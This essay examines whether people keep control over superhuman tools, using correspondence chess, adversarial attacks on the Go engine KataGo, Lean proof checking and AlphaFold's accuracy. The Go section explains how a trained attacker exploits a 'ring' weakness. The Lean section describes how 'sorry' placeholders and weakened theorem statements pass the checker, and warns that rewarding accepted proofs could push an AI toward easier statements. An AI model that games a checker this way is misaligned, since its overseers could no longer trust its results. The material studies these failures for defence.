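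In 2017, Edwards played Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, he put a bishop on d3, a move that people had long dismissed and engines had long rated as bad. It seems to lose a piece, because Black can trap a white knight at the edge of the board. But if Black does so, White can sacrifice the bishop on h7, next to the black king, and win by force. Edwards had reason to consider this sacrifice because he had once written a book about it. His engines continued to rate the idea as bad for days, but when he ran them from the position after the sacrifice, they showed that White was winning.

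In another of Edwards's games, against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas, a book on the opening recommended castling, which would leave White a pawn ahead, and the engines of the time also rated it highly. Edwards knew that the extra pawn would be useless in the resulting ending, because each side would have a queen and a bishop, with the bishops on opposite colours, and the defender could block every advance on the dark squares. He moved a rook instead, reached an ending with rooks and bishops, and won. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards writes that the result was beyond the engines' horizon but "not outside the horizon of a hard-working human".

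In both games, Edwards had full effective control. He could tell that the engine was wrong, had time to prove it, and used the engine to test his idea. But he says these wins came before neural-network engines. Earlier correspondence players had even more chances to outplay one another. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with two wins and 14 draws.

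### The disappearing wins

In the final of the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, which ran from June 2020 to October 2022, 17 players met one another once. Of the 136 games, 119 were draws. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* shows that Steffen Bock lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. A commenter in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a thread on the US Chess forum, checked a couple of those losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were level, so Bock may have lost for reasons that had little to do with chess. The other 16 players produced only four wins in 120 games among themselves.

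Each of those four games had a different winner, and the tournament's table shows those four players tied for first place. Edwards won the title on a tiebreak, by 68.25 to 68. He had beaten Bock and Miroslav Michálek, and he says one of his wins came from a clerical error. If that game had been a draw, he would have finished half a point behind the other three.

In the interview *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* (Carter, 2022), Edwards said that opponents who reply quickly run a high risk of entering the wrong move. At this level, people now have very few engine errors to correct, but they can still add their own. This is consistent with the earlier rule for reviewers, that when a tool is seldom wrong, even rare human slips can outweigh the benefit of human judgement.

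Edwards says that people inspired and directed the long-term plans in his recent games, and he doesn't accept that the best computers simply won. He told Carter that engines are still "miserable planners". His main evidence is his game in the final against Sergey Osipov, which lasted 119 moves and took thousands of hours of his time. For much of the game, his engines gave more than ten moves the same score, so they couldn't help him choose between them. He planned to force one of Black's pawns down the board to b3 and then break through on the other side. By move 71, he had forced it one square forward, from b6 to b5. He thought he could force the next step, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules would then have allowed Osipov to claim a draw. He tried something else, but the game was still drawn.

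A draw is weak evidence that the plan was better than the engine's other suggestions. If all those moves led to a draw, the engine's equal scores were correct. A person may be better at judging which of several equally scored moves will give an opponent the most trouble, but Osipov had engines too. Edwards also blames the Russian team's poor result in the Correspondence Chess Olympiad mainly on sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful computers, which suggests that hardware mattered a lot.

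The next final removed most of the remaining doubt. It began in November 2022, and the ICCF announced its end on 11 August 2025. The federation's official account, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), gives the result as 126 draws and 10 wins. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov. The ten players who received them had drawn all their other games, so they shared the title. The other six had already drawn with Dronov and finished half a point behind.

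Nobody won a game in that final by playing better than an opponent. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum thread started by Uski (2023), Uri Blass had guessed that the only win might come from somebody miscopying an engine's move, but that didn't happen either.

In 2022, Edwards said that the best players didn't believe correspondence chess was dying, according to a *New York Times* excerpt in Slashdot's *Why Correspondence Chess Is Still Popular Among Elite Players*. The game doesn't seem to be dying below the top level. Tani reports that 1,086 players entered the federation's norm tournaments (where players qualify for titles) in 2024, about 6% more than in 2023. But organisers could find only 15 players for the 34th world final instead of the usual 17, and Tani has proposed postponing the 35th because it may be hard to fill.

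### Control without much to contribute

People have as much control over the engines as before, even though they have lost influence over the quality of the moves. Edwards decides which engine to run, which positions to give it, how long to run it and whether to play the move it suggests. In the Osipov game, he took about five days over each move. He doesn't need anyone's permission to disagree with the software, and the worst result of a bad decision is a lost game.

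The player has less control over whether the move is right. Endgame tables give exact answers for positions with few pieces, and a player can test a doubtful move by running the engine from positions later in the game, as Edwards did against Lobanov. But when several good engines agree in a complicated position, even a champion may have no independent way to check them. That matters little in correspondence chess, because the engines' moves are almost always good enough for a draw. It would matter more in a field where the machine was stronger than its users but still made serious mistakes. People can also be useful in such a field, as hurricane forecasters are when they add something to a stronger model's forecast.

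Chess is good evidence that a superhuman system can remain a tool, but weak evidence that such systems will remain tools under economic pressure. Branwen's argument assumes that people want results, whereas chess players compete because they enjoy playing the game themselves. Letting an engine make every move would save them time, but it would also remove their reason for entering a competition.

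Competition still limits players' choice about whether to use engines. Edwards says that a player needs computers to compete effectively in ICCF events. The Correspondence Chess League of America lets members choose between events with engines and events without them, and uses statistics to look for cheating in the events without them. Organisers can do this because they set the rules for everyone in a tournament. A business that gave up a superhuman tool on its own would have no such protection from its rivals.

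### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go engine

An engine can also have a serious weakness that none of its users know about. In Go, players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest Go engine available to the public, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, while its search tries out possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

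Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played thousands of games against a fixed copy, and during its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers didn't look inside the network or change it. The program started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

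The attacker first succeeded by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had trained with. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way against a version of KataGo that didn't search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test, so they trained another one.

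The new attacker exploited a much more serious weakness by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing it. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits, and 72% when it used ten million. Searching that much can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, so users can't solve the problem just by giving the engine more time.

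Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the attacker was still bad at Go. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs can beat the attacker, so these players can't be ranked in a simple order of strength.

People could also copy the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat any human or machine.

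For most of a typical losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The figure often collapsed one move before the attacker captured the ring. A user who relied on this estimate would have had no warning until it was too late.

### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training games. This stopped the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the updated engine at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three kinds of defence more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

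Tseng and colleagues began with later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. Next, they trained an engine over nine rounds. In each round it learned to beat an attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat it again. Finally, they trained a vision transformer to play Go at about the level of the top professionals. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and some people suspected that this made it bad at judging large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

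New attackers beat all three:

| Defence | Engine's visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same version, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same engine, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
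| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attackers used some version of the ring. The exception, in the first row, got KataGo to needlessly give away two stones, which later let the attacker rescue a group that had seemed lost. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

The defences did help. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round engine at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The repaired engines also rarely lost to the attacks they had trained on, but their training didn't carry over well to variations that look much the same to a person. Changing the network didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An engine that practises only against copies of itself may never have to learn about rings.

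The researchers think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make an engine safe, but finding those attacks takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method of looking for weaknesses that needs less computation. It searches for situations that an AI player handles badly, without training an opponent.

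### Why a high average gives no warning

A win rate averages over the games that people happened to play. Suppose an engine wins 99.9% of ordinary games but only 3% of those in which the opponent knows the ring trick. If one game in 10,000 is of the second kind, its overall win rate is

0.9999 × 99.9% + 0.0001 × 3% ≈ 99.89%.

The weakness lowers the engine's average win rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice. But an opponent who knows the trick can use it every time, and the engine wins only 3% of those games. Wang and colleagues accept that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable, but the same arithmetic applies to any system with a rare weakness that somebody can trigger deliberately.

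Sometimes users can work out where a strong system is likely to fail. In *ChessArena* (2025), Stockfish solved 98.4% of a set of chess puzzles, but only 91.5% of the hardest group. That group was a seventh of the set and accounted for about three-quarters of the failures, so a user would know to be more careful with hard puzzles. Using difficulty as a guide would fail in Go, because the ring positions are easy for people. Beginners can learn to defend against the attack once someone explains it, so a user would have no reason to take special care with such positions.

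Consulting a second engine is a limited check on the first. The program that Wang and colleagues had trained only against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against another engine, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But people who understood its method adapted it and beat both, along with several other leading engines. If two engines have learned in similar ways, they may agree only because they share a weakness.

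An amateur who knows about the rings is therefore a better check on this one point than a second superhuman engine. But the amateur has to know what to look for. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and analysed their games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness before a program built to beat KataGo did. Someone reviewing an ordinary game with the engine can still trust most of its suggestions, because neither player was trying to build a ring.

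## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

When a Go engine recommends a move, usually only another engine is strong enough to judge it, and the two may share a weakness. Mathematicians are better off, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Similarly, a simple program may be able to check a proof step by step, even if the proof took decades to find.

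### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing proofs in a formal language and checking them. Mathematicians favour Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its main library, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Anyone writing a new proof can cite these theorems instead of proving them again.

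Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. A person states the theorem in Lean's language: if *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m* for some whole numbers *k* and *m*, then there is a whole number *j* such that *a* + *b* = 2*j*.
2. An AI supplies a proof. It proposes *j* = *k* + *m* and cites a theorem from the library to show that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*).
3. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and theorems it has already accepted. If the AI had proposed *j* = *k* × *m*, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

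People have to trust only the kernel to check the reasoning. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The AI can guess, make mistakes or try to cheat, but a false step should still fail the check. Users still have to make sure that the finished proof adds no assumptions and has no gaps. Lean lets people mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it later, and *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that this placeholder will "prove" anything.

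By the earlier rule for reviewers, human review makes results worse when reviewers overturn too many right answers. A kernel doesn't have this problem. If a detail is missing, it may reject an argument that a mathematician would accept, but that only makes more work for the author. Its *w* is therefore zero, which makes the threshold *w* / (*w* + *c*) zero too, so the check improves accuracy however rarely the AI is wrong. Few other fields have a check this good. Biologists have to confirm a protein's shape in a laboratory, and programmers usually test software on only some of its possible inputs.

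Kernels can have bugs too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, got past Lean's kernel because of a bug, which developers fixed within days. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. AI models wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent, assuming that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. The five kernels aren't fully independent, since one closely follows the official kernel and another is a translation of the AI-written one. But people can read a kernel's code and prove things about it, which they can't do with a Go engine's network.

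### From a specialised prover to general models

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a narrow system that writes proofs in Lean. Its developers needed far more practice problems than people had translated into Lean by hand. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that they used a language model to translate about a million problems, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. AlphaProof then learned by trial and error, with Lean rather than people checking its attempts. Before solving a hard problem, it practised on variants of it.

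AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The result was remarkable but not superhuman. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a later prover, Aristotle, reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and that two others solved all 12 problems from that year's Putnam competition for undergraduates.

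The strongest results of 2026, though, came from more general models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes a large collection of new results to an "internal frontier model". In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which implies that prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they would be by chance. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

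The safeguard here is the checker, not the narrowness of the AI. Lean's kernel applies the same rules to a proof whether it came from AlphaProof, a general model or a student. But it checks only the proof. If a general model also has access to files or the internet, Lean doesn't limit what the model does with them. Even checking a proof involves running code the AI wrote. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard checked a proof from Anthropic, he first isolated the code from the rest of his computer in case it deleted his files.

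### Checked and unchecked manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena blog. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

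By themselves, these withdrawals are weak evidence for computer checking. All three resulted from the same error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a random error would more likely than not have been in one of those. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that the kernel would reject a line with the wrong sign, because it doesn't follow from the line before it. There is also evidence beyond these manuscripts. Aaronson wrote that, by 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had needed retraction. OpenAI had warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

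But a manuscript can come with Lean code that doesn't cover its main claim. Buzzard writes on Xena that this was true of about 38 of the 290 theorems with code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the kernel has checked the main claim.

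Anyone may inspect a very long proof, but at present few outsiders have the equipment to check it themselves. In September, Anthropic translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, which took 11 days. People spent about 20 work-years translating a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the best way to pack spheres. When Buzzard tried to run Anthropic's code, his machine quickly ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says the current way of using the additional kernels does not scale to projects this large.

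### Relying on a proof before understanding it

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies a limit on how much faster a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of bits than a classical one can. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had reduced the problem of proving this limit to one about polynomials.

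PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits, each either 0 or 1:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

A bit's influence is the change in *f* when the bit flips, squared and then averaged over all inputs. Flipping *x*₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of *x*₃ is 0.01. Flipping *x*₁ changes *f* by 0.2, but only when *x*₂ is 1, which is half the time, so the influence of *x*₁ is 0.04 / 2 = 0.02. The influence of *x*₂ is also 0.02.

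The conjecture says that for any such polynomial *f* whose values stay between 0 and 1, at least one bit must have a certain minimum influence. This minimum depends on how much *f* varies and on its degree (the largest number of bits multiplied together), but not on the total number of bits.

The probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, and its degree is at most twice the number of times the computer reads the input. An ordinary computer can therefore keep reading the most influential unread bit until the remaining bits hardly matter. For most random strings, it can predict the quantum computer's answer without exponentially more reads.

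PSI's system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson says he hasn't yet understood the proof but believes it because it has a Lean certificate and experts have already worked through it. An earlier attempt, which he blogged about in 2019, turned out to be wrong.

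The experts were four researchers who had proved a special case in August. They read the proof, sent PSI comments and wrote a shorter account of it for other specialists. Lean had already checked the logic, so their main contribution was to explain why the theorem is true. Experts can also check whether the theorem in the code is the one people wanted, which Lean's kernel can't do.

### True as written, irrelevant as intended

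In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Someone who forgets this might write *a* − *b* = 0 to mean that *a* and *b* are equal, but the condition also holds whenever *b* is larger than *a*.

In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately used Lean's subtraction of natural numbers, which gives 0 when the result would be negative, to produce a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. The intended claim was that for every even number *n* from 6 upwards, there are odd primes *p* and *q* with *p* + *q* = *n*. Replacing the equation with (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0 makes the theorem trivial, because *p* = *q* = 3 always works. If *n* is 20, for example, Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0, although 3 + 3 is not 20.

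All six kernels that Karazoupis used correctly accepted the proof, since the theorem is true as written. He then tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers and found that its sum was correct only for 6. Reading the statement carefully would have exposed this problem, which a seventh kernel would also have missed.

Some mistakes are easier to notice. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. This version fails to exclude zero, so it is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. No valid proof of it exists, and whoever wrote it should eventually work out why. Lean therefore gives some protection against statements that claim too much, but very little against statements that claim too little. Developers who reward an AI for getting proofs accepted could encourage it to produce these weaker statements, because they are easier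 to prove.

The obvious remedy is for people to write, or at least read, the statement and leave only the proof to the AI. A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so this is manageable. But people must also check the definitions the statement uses, and some statements need thousands of lines of them. One version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond what mathlib contains.

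The company Axiom has published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. On the Xena blog, Buzzard says he has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is reasonable, since a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false, but a successful proof is a much less direct check than reading the definitions.

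Even when a theorem is correct, Lean may have checked a different proof from the one in the paper. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down under an outside force. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. This doesn't undermine the theorem Lean checked, but it means readers can't assume Lean checked every step in the paper.

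### Proofs that few people understand

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that she found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help. By his account, the paper cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and its main construction was "some alien craziness". The proof had a Lean certificate, but when Aaronson wrote about the release, almost nobody had understood any of the proofs in it.

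Mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't checked. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can verify every result, and presents Lean as a way to reduce it. In the past, though, the author of a proof normally understood it and could explain the idea to others. Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years extracting the ideas from the Riemann proof.

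Understanding proofs also matters for control, because the people who check a formal statement must know the subject well enough to spot a wrong definition, and they learn much of that by working through proofs. If mathematicians stop doing so, the kernel will be as reliable as before, but people will be worse at specifying what it should check. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a coordinated effort to translate mathematics into formal code, but think a badly managed one would probably do lasting damage.

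The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have started to test whether authors understand their own papers. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and that such authors might be unable to answer basic questions after a talk. The committee also feared receiving too many papers to discuss properly.

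For the 2027 STOC conference, each author may submit at most five papers, and every paper must be public and carry its authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI. At least one author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. The *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

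None of these rules requires a computer-checked proof. They test whether an author understands the proof, which Lean can't do, but they don't test it very strictly, since reviewers don't have to watch the videos and an author can rehearse an explanation without being able to answer questions about it. Submissions also roughly doubled despite the limit of five papers. The two previous conferences each received about 800, and the STOC list for 2027 has 1,665. The committee describes the rules as experiments and plans to learn from the results before the next conference.

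## Protein-structure prediction

No program can check a protein's predicted shape the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. Someone has to make the protein and measure it. This takes far longer, but the measurement doesn't depend on the software that made the prediction.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. Biologists can read the order of the residues from a gene, but working out the shape, which largely determines what the protein does, can take months or years in a laboratory. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, experimenters had found the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions with known sequences.

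AlphaFold 2 had already won CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years. The organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet released. AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

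AlphaFold therefore predicts a protein's shape from its sequence with superhuman speed and accuracy. It isn't more accurate than a good experiment, and it doesn't outperform human experts on every type of molecule. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the next version predicted RNA structures from a later CASP round less accurately than the best entry that human experts had helped to prepare.

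### From a sequence to a list of coordinates

AlphaFold 2 works in three stages.

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that tend to change together are therefore probably close to each other.
2. A neural network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of residues, which it revises many times. The design of the network encourages entries that fit together geometrically. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart.
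3. A second part of the network starts with every residue at the same point, then moves and rotates them into place. It feeds the result back through the whole network several times to refine it.

AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It replaces the third stage with diffusion, a method also common in image generators. In training, the network receives real structures with random noise added to the atoms' positions and learns to recover the true positions. To make a prediction, it starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step.

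Both versions output the coordinates of atoms and confidence scores. They can't order a chemical or start an experiment. They normally predict a single still shape, although many proteins move. Abramson and colleagues describe a family of proteins that are open when nothing is attached to them and closed when they bind certain small molecules. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. The prediction can also depend on what the user supplies. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026), AlphaFold 2 predicted one fold for a protein when it had the full set of related sequences and a completely different fold when it had only one relative.

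### Deciding which parts to trust

AlphaFold gives each residue a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The test compares the distances between a residue and its neighbours in a prediction with the same distances in the real structure. AlphaFold doesn't have the real structure, so it estimates what the score would be. These estimates are good on average. Jumper and colleagues compared them with scores calculated from the real structures of 10,795 protein chains, and by their fitted line, a pLDDT of 90 corresponds to a true score of about 88.6.

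Because pLDDT is local, it can be high throughout a protein even if two well-predicted parts are in the wrong positions relative to each other. Predicted aligned error (PAE) measures confidence in these relative positions. For each pair of residues X and Y, it estimates how far X would be from its true position, in ångströms, if the predicted and real structures were aligned at Y.

Suppose a biologist looks up a hypothetical protein of 300 residues, with two compact parts, known as domains, joined by a short linker. The PAE is about 2 Å within each domain but 20 Å between them. The error rates below come from *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023), which compared predictions for 102 proteins with experimental data. Each rate is the share of residues whose central carbon atom was more than 2 Å out of place.

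| Region | Residues | pLDDT | Error rate at that pLDDT | Expected errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First domain | 120 | 94 | 10% | 12 |
| Linker | 30 | 42 | 77% | 23 |
| Second domain | 150 | 84 | 22% | 33 |

The biologist can use the shape of the first domain and, with more caution, the second. The predicted path of the linker is useless, although its low score may indicate that the linker has no fixed shape. The high PAE means the predicted angle between the domains is little better than a guess, so it would be a mistake to look for a drug that fits the gap between them. Working laboratories use similar rules. *The mechanism for polar localization of the type IVa pilus machine*, a bacterial study, treated regions with a pLDDT below 50 as uninterpretable and used PAE to judge the positions of domains.

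Even in the first domain, the biologist can't tell from the scores whether a particular binding site contains errors. A drug's binding site might involve ten residues, and at a 10% error rate, one of them would be wrong on average. If errors were independent, all ten would be right only 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). Errors tend to cluster, so the chance that all ten are right is probably higher.

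### How often confident predictions are wrong

Terwilliger and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2 against maps of electron density, which show roughly where a protein's atoms are in a crystal. They made the maps from X-ray data with help from AlphaFold, but without using the structures crystallographers had published, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The published structures nevertheless matched the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, against 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions.

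Some of the disagreement is natural, because the same protein can take a slightly different shape in another crystal. In pairs of such crystals, 5% of the central carbon atoms were more than 2 Å apart, half the rate for AlphaFold's most confident predictions. The researchers also measured errors after lining up whole proteins, so their figures include domains that had the right shape but were in the wrong place, which PAE rather than pLDDT is meant to detect.

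AlphaFold also got some side chains wrong. These stick out from the backbone and do much of a protein's chemistry. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 7% of the side chains clearly conflicted with the experimental data, compared with 2% in the paired crystals. AlphaFold was no better at the residues biologists cared about most. Of 733 that the original publications had mentioned by name, 53 (7%) were wrong.

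These results are now historical, and they came from fairly easy proteins. AlphaFold was very confident about 86% of the residues in the sample, but only 36% of those in human proteins as a whole. In *Fold or flop*, Sarti and Cazals (2026) checked the human predictions in AlphaFold's public database, which still come from AlphaFold 2, using a second score based on how tightly the residues around each point are packed. In 3,711 of 23,393 predictions (15.8%), at least a tenth of the residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more but looked implausible by the new score. In 480 predictions, at least half did.

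Most of the suspicious residues were in long, bent helices. Standard quality checks missed them because they mainly assess local details, and each short stretch of such a helix looks normal. But the 15.8% figure is how often two scores disagreed, not an error rate. Sarti and Cazals had no fully reliable set of right and wrong answers for measuring their own score's accuracy. AlphaFold's score can also be too low. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) describes low-scoring regions that turned out to be mostly correct.

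### Structure that isn't there

Some proteins, and parts of many others, have no stable shape. AlphaFold 2 usually draws these disordered regions as long, loose ribbons, which experienced users recognise. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, which produces neat local structure even when the overall arrangement is uncertain, so it can show a compact shape where none exists. Its developers reduced this problem by training it partly on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model, which draws disordered regions as loose loops. Abramson and colleagues say that the remaining false structures usually have very low confidence scores, though they may not look as obviously wrong as the ribbons.

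In *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 on 72 proteins, each more than 75% disordered. They counted 22% of the residues as "hallucinations", some of which AlphaFold 3 had predicted with high confidence. This figure includes both invented structure and residues that do have a stable structure but that AlphaFold 3 gave a confidence score below 70. A score that is too low may lead a biologist to ignore something useful, but it doesn't invent structure, so the share of invented structure must be below 22%.

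Gopalan and Narayanan also made 15 predictions for each protein, using three random starting points, and the scores hardly changed. Running the software again is therefore a poor check on this kind of error.

DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team, though the database and prediction server are still available. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that John Moult, CASP's co-founder, was not surprised. Moult called the original problem "largely solved" in 2020, but he says predicting how proteins change shape and bind other molecules has not reached that point. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that DeepMind launched, announced a system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of how small molecules bind to proteins.

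### Nothing happens until someone acts

In the classic use of AlphaFold, a biologist chooses a protein and uses the prediction to decide whether to do an experiment. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the prediction as an "exceptionally useful" hypothesis. The usual harm from a wrong prediction is a failed experiment. Scientists don't have to decide in seconds, and they can ignore a prediction they distrust without asking anyone's permission.

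Few people could improve on AlphaFold's predicted coordinates by looking at them, but a biologist, unlike a chess player using an engine, can check the prediction independently by measuring the protein. Effective control here depends on someone being able and willing to make that measurement. Even though AlphaFold takes no action itself, a user who believes its prediction without that check has only nominal control.

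Researchers now also use predictions to determine structures experimentally. Measuring how X-rays scatter from a crystal gives crystallographers only some of the information they need to calculate the structure, but they can fill in the rest by starting from a similar known structure. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) reports that AlphaFold's predictions have often served as the starting point, including when every known structure had failed. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* (2023) describes software that automates the process, alternating between predicting the structure and fitting a model to the X-ray data.

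AlphaFold's mistakes could easily end up in the structure that is supposed to test it, which would make the test circular. Crystallographers' standard defence is to set aside a small share of the X-ray measurements before they start fitting. They then calculate how well the finished model accounts for those measurements, a figure known as the free R value. A helix that doesn't exist in the protein may improve the fit to the data the software used, but it shouldn't improve the free R value. The check stays independent even though most of the steps are automatic.

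### From one protein to millions

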